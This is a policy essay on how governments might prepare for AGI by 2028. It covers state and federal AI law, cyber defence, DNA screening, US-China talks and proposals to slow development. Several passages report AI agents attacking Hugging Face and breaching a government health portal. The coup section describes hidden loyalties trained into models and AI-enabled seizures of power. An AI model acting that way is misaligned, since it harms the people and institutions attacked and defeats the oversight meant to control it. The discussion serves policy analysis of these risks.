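Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) explains that the June executive order expressly creates no power to license AI models or approve them in advance. The administration's short-lived restrictions on models from Anthropic and OpenAI show that it can still put great pressure on a company. Such pressure is different from a procedure that specifies what evidence justifies a halt, who decides and how the company can appeal.

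State penalties would not stop a determined developer. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its reported revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic earns

$65 billion / 8,760 hours ≈ $7.4 million an hour

and would earn back the larger fine in about 24 minutes. The EU can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which on $65 billion would be almost $2 billion. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market.

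Even the EU's power is limited to what a company sells there. It couldn't stop a developer in California from training a model or using it internally, and neither could any American law scheduled to take effect. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but the proposal is not yet law.

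A working law would have to allow separate orders to stop training and to stop internal use, because stopping training prevents the next model but doesn't keep a company from using a dangerous one it already has. Either kind of order could expire after, say, 30 days unless a court extended it, which would limit the damage from a false alarm. Officials would check compliance using data-centre records and electricity data, so they would need access to both before an emergency.

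Without such a law, the decision belongs to the companies. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, it dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company reasonably argues that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But for the same reason, a company's own policy can't replace a rule that binds its rivals too.

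OpenAI has proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case makes the developer show that a model is safe instead of making others show that it is dangerous. The nuclear and railway industries have long relied on safety cases, and their regulators can reject one and keep the plant or line closed. OpenAI's safety cases would have that force only if someone outside the company had the right to reject them.

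Companies do adapt their policies to the law, though. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework that it had designed to meet all three states' requirements, and it endorsed the bill.

### Washington and the states

The federal government has been trying to restrict state AI laws for a year but has not passed a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws.

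These moves can work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had decided the cases against the original. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how a White House letter helped stop a Utah bill that resembled the other states' laws on frontier models. The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

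The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Her version is much safer for a 2028 date, because it adds national rules without cancelling state rules that will already be in force. A different draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years. If that freeze began in 2027, it would last until 2030.

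Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a federal law more likely, but it may not come in time. The president has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on the results that Lau and colleagues give.

### Cost, secrecy and capture

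The technology industry's main objection is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions and covers every kind of state AI law, not just those on frontier models. The frontier model laws place their heaviest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who can afford an audit.

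Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group, has a better argument about inconsistency. He worries that states will define the same products differently, and that smaller firms will leave states where complying is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is still a modest problem for frontier developers, since the three state laws resemble one another. It would grow if many states wrote their own laws, and a strong federal minimum would give them less reason to.

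Delay costs the companies more than audits do. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, or $6.5 billion a year, delaying its release by 30 days for a review would cost the company about $530 million in postponed sales. That is a good reason to begin testing while the company is still preparing the release.

The need for secrecy is harder to reconcile with public oversight. Publishing a full test for biological weapons could help someone build one, and the details of a training method are valuable to competitors. Illinois gives officials the full audit and the public a redacted summary. This is sensible if the officials can understand the audit and keep it safe, which a state emergency agency may struggle to do. Secrecy can also protect the government from criticism. If the NSA's standard, results and reasons all stay classified, voters can't tell whether a decision was careful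 or a favour to a company.

An overseer may also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it oversees. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Hassabis's plan could be captured because industry would provide most of the money and help write the first tests. The accord is more vulnerable, since the companies choose and pay their own auditors. But government control also has risks. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre now report informally to a White House office, which critics fear will soften findings that the industry dislikes.

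Better design can reduce both risks. A regulator could assign auditors to companies and move them every few years, so that no auditor depends on pleasing one client. A compulsory levy could pay for testing, so that no company could withhold its share. A centre with the same budget as Britain's would cost about $80 million a year, or roughly 0.06% of the $135 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together reportedly earn at current rates. Its director could serve a fixed term and be required to publish results, leaving out only dangerous details.

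## Jobs, security and relations between states: what a 2028 date requires and what exists

Even if AI developers were well regulated, other parts of government would still have to support laid-off workers and repair software in places such as hospitals. Many of the programmes for this take longer to build than the two years left before the end of 2028.

### Income for people who lose work

Unemployment insurance is the quickest tool because the offices and payment systems already exist. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and most states were paying it within about a month. Many states' computers were too old to calculate a share of each person's wages, so everyone got the same supplement. Federal auditors later estimated that fraud in the pandemic programmes totalled at least $100 billion.

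If AI put five million Americans out of work for a year, the same supplement would cost

5,000,000 people × 52 weeks × $600 ≈ $156 billion

or about half a percent of what the American economy produces in a year. The government could afford that. It also has a model for starting payments automatically. A federal programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 weeks or more of payments in a state where unemployment is high enough. But its main test compares unemployment with the previous two years, so the extra weeks can stop while many people are still out of work. Congress could fix that with a short bill.

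People who never get a first job are harder to help. The payroll evidence suggests that AI has affected the youngest workers most, and small businesses are much more likely to skip a hire than to lay someone off. Graduates who can't find a first job have no earnings record, so they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. A subsidy for employers who hire beginners would reach these graduates, but it would need its own law and budget.

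Retraining takes longer, and the evidence for it is mixed. Trade Adjustment Assistance, for decades the main American programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, paid for courses and extended income support. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less than similar workers four years later. The economist Benjamin Hyman, using a different method, found that trainees earned about $50,000 more over ten years. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

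With rapid AI progress, displaced workers would risk retraining for jobs that are soon automated too, a risk that import competition mostly didn't pose. For example, if a year-long course costs $50,000 in fees and lost pay and raises earnings by $10,000 a year, the student breaks even after five years in the new job. If AI can do that job after three, the student has lost $20,000. Broad, fast automation of office work would also send many displaced workers into whichever occupations still looked safe, lowering pay there.

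| Tool | What exists in the United States | What could work by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | State programmes and Extended Benefits | Higher and longer payments, within weeks of a law |
| Retraining | Federal grants, from July 2026, for courses as short as eight weeks | Short courses, if there are jobs at the end of them |
| Portable benefits, which workers keep when they change jobs | A 2023 law in Utah; a pilot for delivery drivers in Pennsylvania | Small schemes, mostly for gig workers |
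| Sharing the gains | Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil fund; federal investment accounts with $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028 | Cash payments through the tax system, if Congress finds the money |
| Counting the losses | A 2025 Senate bill to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI | Quarterly figures, if Congress passes it in 2027 |

The children's accounts are the closest thing to a national share in AI profits, since they hold US stock funds. But the children normally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18, in the 2040s.

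A tax on AI companies would not raise much yet. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that 3% of AI companies' revenue might go to the government for redistribution. At OpenAI and Anthropic's reported combined revenue of $135 billion a year, that would raise about $4 billion, or $15 for each American adult. The tax would raise more as revenue grew, but if most of the gains go to firms that use AI and to their shareholders, a government would have to tax profits and capital much more widely. The main obstacle to that would be political opposition, and two years is a short time to overcome it.

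The federal government's main AI effort focuses on threats. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Mint calls this remit a fine starting place, but a plan for threats won't give state unemployment offices the guidance they need.

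### Flaws that appear faster than repairs

Defences against cyberattack matter whether or not AGI arrives, because attackers already use AI. A letter to Clayton that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November lists recent cases. In October, AI found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites run on, and governments and companies took sites offline to fix the flaws. Large American banks have also found AI agents inside customers' accounts, and sometimes can't tell whether a customer or a criminal sent them.

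The letter's central complaint is about timing. AI finds flaws quickly, while organisations need weeks or months to test and install each repair. The average number of unrepaired flaws is

open flaws = new flaws per day × days to repair each one

A hospital group that learns of two serious security flaws a day and takes 30 days to fix each one has 60 open at any time. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the number rises to 600, and the group would have to cut its repair time to three days to stay at 60. Better AI for finding flaws makes defenders worse off until they speed up repairs.

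The letter calls for defensive AI that writes and tests fixes, and for temporary measures that block an attack until the permanent fix is ready. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set standards for such tools and that the federal cybersecurity agency help banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses adopt them. Large banks could do much of this in 2027, but a small hospital with two technicians and a machine that runs twenty-year-old software probably could not, even though it needs the help more.

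Information about attacks also has to be shared. On 12 November Clayton's task force discussed national standards for reporting AI safety incidents, and ways for companies that run critical services to report attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December. Renewing it is among the easiest preparations, since the arrangements built on it already work.

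Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force has also urged regulators not to punish companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. This would give companies less reason to hide breaches, but also less reason to spend money preventing them. Limiting the relief to firms that kept their defences up to date and reported the breach quickly would preserve most of the benefit.

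Cyber defence may also give governments warning of AGI. A July 2026 paper listed on the World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* page argues that new AI abilities may show up in hacking before they do in benchmarks. Security teams would notice them in days, whereas employment figures could take years to change.

### Screening DNA orders

A person who designs a dangerous virus with AI's help still has to make it. The companies that synthesise custom DNA for many laboratories can check each order against known pathogens and refuse suspicious ones. Until now, American companies have done this voluntarily. Gammack, writing from inside the industry in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that this is a weakness because screening costs money and a supplier that skips it may win the order.

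On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through a screening system that NIST has tested.
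- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised.
- Screening systems must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Violators can lose their funding and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The penalties are serious, particularly because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further objections from biologists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could stay under the 50-unit limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines don't reach the many already in use, and that there are ways to make a dangerous pathogen without ordering its DNA. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, without guaranteed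 funding.

The policy also shows how long preparation can take. President Trump ordered it in May 2025, the White House missed its deadline by 15 months, and the rules take full effect in October 2027. The whole process will have taken 29 months, even though much of the industry wanted the policy. A measure begun now that took as long would be ready in the spring of 2029.

Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one of them, S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to do this screening. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the next Congress to pass a combined version early in its term and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules.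 On that schedule, binding rules for the whole American market would arrive in the first half of 2028, with little room for delay.

Perfect screening is out of reach, so it helps to know what imperfect screening achieves. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give them as more than 80% of suppliers screening their orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a randomly chosen supplier would catch a dangerous order 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. For someone who sends the same order to three suppliers,

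chance that at least one fills it = 1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%

chance that at least one flags it = 1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%

So even if Sentinel Bio met its targets, refusals alone would often fail to stop a persistent buyer. But the buyer would almost certainly leave a trace, which makes the reporting duty the most valuable part of the new policy, provided the FBI reads the reports in time. The calculation assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers are lax, and keeping them uncertain is a separate Sentinel Bio target. AI may also lower the 72% by redesigning a sequence to keep its function without resembling anything in the databases, as Gammack warns.

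Buyers can also order from abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of any supplier that wants to sell to Americans. That could work fairly quickly for exporters, but it wouldn't affect suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

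### Two task forces and many rehearsals

The Trump administration now has two bodies for superintelligence. The larger is Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which the president announced on 4 October. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It is reviewing how the government learns about breaches and other AI incidents, and will recommend better responses "under existing authorities", so anything that requires a new statute will have to wait for Congress after the force reports in February.

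The force started by warning AI companies to report incidents, telling them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It has only 120 days to hear from a wide range of groups, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) lists as consumers, religious organisations and companies that run critical infrastructure.

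The second body is a Justice Department task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation. It also takes over the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which was set up to challenge state AI laws, so the same body will coordinate prosecutions of criminal uses of AI and oppose some of the states' attempts to regulate it.

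Neither task force has yet had to handle a major emergency, but officials have practised for one in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and must recommend a response to a development in AI. A participant playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a sign that transformative AI is on its way.

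RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. Each run lasts two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 hours of players' time, an average of 13 or 14 players a run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which is responsible for the runs, now says it has held hundreds of simulations.

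The most specific findings concern biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities the government would need and suggests how to use them in a crisis. These abilities include tracking the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, better biological surveillance to spot outbreaks early, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. DNA screening can't replace any of these, since they matter most once a dangerous design or virus has got out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a different crisis.

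A crisis exercise can show that a committee doesn't know whom to call or what it may legally order, but not whether a missing capability would have worked, because the organisers write the crisis and decide what happens next. Still, exercises are among the few preparations a government can finish in weeks. European governments have begun holding them too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials per country played cabinet ministers.

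### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can still be harmed by one. VOA reports in *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* that Australia said this year an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

Negele and colleagues examined Europe's position for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They define readiness for AGI by three tests:

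1. Awareness, meaning that governments can follow what the leading developers are doing.
2. Leverage, meaning that Europe has a strong position in the chain of companies that produce AI.
3. Robustness, meaning that European policies are coherent, have enough money behind them and fit together.

They conclude that Europe is not adequately prepared on any of them. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the best. The time horizon of leading models has been doubling about every four months, so that lag amounts to one and a half to three doublings. When the best model can do 40-hour tasks, a European one would manage tasks of between 5 and 14 hours. If AI research speeds up, the same number of months will mean a wider gap.

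Europe's strongest source of leverage is probably ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would only slow chip production years later, so the threat is weak on a 2028 timeline. Europe's dependence on American AI is a more immediate problem. When the Trump administration briefly banned worldwide access to Anthropic's Mythos model, European users lost access and had no say in the decision.

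European leaders have made statements consistent with an early date. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The Commission's action plan for AI also mentions progress towards AGI. But Negele and colleagues found that existing strategies don't bring together the policy areas AGI would affect.

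Their AGI Preparedness Report is meant to do that. It would examine how Europe can gain from AGI without becoming dependent, how its institutions can cope with rapid change, and what it can do for international stability. Negele and colleagues want the report's leader to have exceptional political authority and technical credibility. That would help with the third test, where the difficulty is getting many governments and departments to act together. It would do less for leverage by 2028, because building data centres and competitive companies takes longer than writing a report.

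A smaller country can do some things sooner. Its contracts with AI companies can require prompt notice of incidents and continued service during a dispute. It can also make sure essential services can run on a second supplier's model or without AI. Canada has at least started planning. Its Privy Council Office held a full-day scenario exercise in 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately.

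### Washington and Beijing

After President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. In their statements, the United States called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China called it an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI, Announce Creation Of Nuclear-Hotline-Style* (2026). More importantly, the White House gave no start date for the channel, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

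By mid-November the two governments were still developing the alert channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying in a speech that they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Three days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

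Bessent then announced a further agreement that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But neither government put the agreement in a written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts*). At the same summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi asked for closer coordination (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA ‘sob*).

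The military agreement is worth having, but "involved" could mean very little. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer approves them, the officer has 36 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people. A written version of the agreement could list those decisions, starting with any use of nuclear weapons.

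A different weakness of the incident channel is that a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold and assign technical staff. OpenAI, for example, took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a hospital in Shanghai, American officials could not have told China during that week whether the attack was an accident, and Chinese officials would have had to guess.

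The two governments could finish a basic channel in 2027, because it needs only a few experts on each side, a short list of reportable events and a monthly practice call. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Negotiating over DNA screening would be a good test of whether he is right. ChinaTalk argues that it belongs on the agenda because it costs AI developers almost nothing and is fairly easy to verify. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

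### If one group controls the best systems

A ruler who wants to ignore the law has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, clerks can deliberately lose paperwork, and engineers can leak the plan. AI that can do those jobs would remove that check. Negele and colleagues treat a shift of power to individuals, or to AI systems themselves, as one of the two main ways AGI could upset international politics.

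In a 2025 paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable system to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone who might resist.

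The common argument that rivals catch up within months, so no company stays ahead for long, offers some reassurance about a slow accumulation of power. It offers much less about a coup, which might take days, or about a government that controls every developer in its territory. A company also doesn't need AGI on the strictest definition to seize power. A system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but useless at physical tasks such as cooking could be enough.

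Some safeguards would be feasible by 2028 because they are mainly rules about who may do what. A law could require AI in the armed forces and police to refuse clearly illegal orders, whoever gives them, and to keep records that a court or legislature can inspect. Independent testers could search a model for hidden loyalties before the military adopts it, although nobody has a reliable way to find a well-hidden one. Developers could ensure that no executive can use an unreleased model without leaving a record that others see. Legislatures and courts could have access to models as good as the executive branch's, so that they can check its work.

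If a military AI is to refuse some orders, somebody has to specify which ones. If the developer does this, a private company gains a veto over an elected government. Legislators could instead decide the rules in public and leave the company to show that its model follows them.

Little of this exists yet. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human responsibility as the American military adopts AI, and Congress has passed neither, according to Frudd. The Pentagon has announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The Super Intelligence Force answers to the president and his chief of staff, as is normal for a White House task force, so Congress will need its own experts to judge its recommendations.

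Wider access would weaken any one group's control, but it would also make dangerous abilities available to more criminals. Many institutions can use a powerful model on the developer's computers, with safeguards and records, without anyone publishing its weights. This limits misuse and still prevents the president or the company's chief executive from having a monopoly on the model's advice. The company could still cut off everyone else's access, so the contracts would have to say when it may do so.

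## Whether to slow development to gain time

Many of the preparations for AGI in 2028 would take longer than two years. Governments could gain time by slowing AI development, or by getting companies to slow it themselves. Some heads of AI companies now favour a slowdown, though campaigners think the one they want is far too small. President Trump doesn't want any slowdown.

### Pace, stop or press on

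Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Training would continue throughout the slowdown. Outside evaluators would first work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would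 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Employees had already asked for something similar. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 signatures on their statement on 28 July, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,200, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they don't ask for a pause.

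The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Hassabis would let his proposed standards body coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary". Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thinks research is unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse, but AI could still improve just as fast inside the companies.

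Others want development to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty to enforce such a ban. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so reaching the limit would take them

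10²⁴ / (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

A group small enough to escape monitoring therefore couldn't break the limit quickly.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

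The usual argument against slowing down is competition with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks considers fears of human extinction exaggerated, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

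Some opponents distrust whoever would set the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut AI down (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, fears that the leading companies would write rules that preserve their lead. Gomez's objection is a good one against rules that require expensive paperwork, but weaker against a limit on the speed of development, which would give slower companies time to catch up.

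### What a waiting period would achieve

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law. The law's most novel element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. After training a frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more advanced models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

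Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85. In Häggström's example, there are six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months, roughly what Amodei hopes to gain.

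The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of T days costs

T × (1 − 1/s) days

If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 75-day wait sets research back by 12.5 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait sets it back by about two. If the model doubles the speed of research, the 75-day wait sets it back by 37.5 days. The rule would therefore have little effect on gradual progress but would do much more to slow a sudden acceleration, which is what Amodei most wants to prevent.

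### Whether the time would be well spent

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). The company has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, although the count doesn't show how many are serious.

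Alignment is harder to schedule than repairs. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, criticizes Amodei for never explaining why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if they couldn't. People who want to pace AI and people who want to stop it disagree mainly about this. If safety is a difficult engineering job, an extra year or two may be enough to finish it, but if nobody yet knows how to do the job, a fixed delay might end with the problem unsolved.

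Making further progress conditional on safety would deal with both possibilities, but the condition might never be met to everyone's satisfaction, in which case pacing development would amount to stopping it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is less sure that a slowdown is necessary. Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* sets out its view. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the think tank thinks the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but finds it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It recommends preparing anyway, partly because public anger at AI could otherwise produce badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres.

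### Whether rivals would follow

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". He says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

A developer that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it disappears after 18 months. By then the Americans have done nine months of work, so they have gained nine months. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead, but the delay would be the same. The United States could therefore gain 6 to 12 months by itself, and Anthropic could gain a few months at most.

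This assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace without a leader to copy. thezvi doubts they would advance the frontier much on their own. The United States could also lengthen its lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which Amodei and the Institute for Progress recommend.

But such controls could make an agreement with China harder to reach. The state newspaper Global Times has called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, as Alberto reports. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The risk that China would continue developing AI is an objection only to a pause that leaves China out. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

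None of the agreements announced since October appears to limit the pace of development. OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Amodei has asked the government to consider an antitrust exemption for such cooperation, but OpenAI's policy chief thinks an exemption is unnecessary.

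The "joint guardrails" Trump mentioned in November don't appear to limit the pace of development either, since the only commitment officials have described concerns military operations.

### Chips left over for later

A slowdown can also store up a sudden jump. If governments froze training compute for a year, better algorithms would still triple what developers could do with it, at the growth rates of early 2025. Companies might meanwhile keep buying chips. When the freeze ended, they could use four times as much compute at once:

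3 × 4 = 12 times the effective compute of a year earlier

That is where they would have been without the freeze, but they would have made most of the jump in one step, leaving researchers fewer intermediate models to study.

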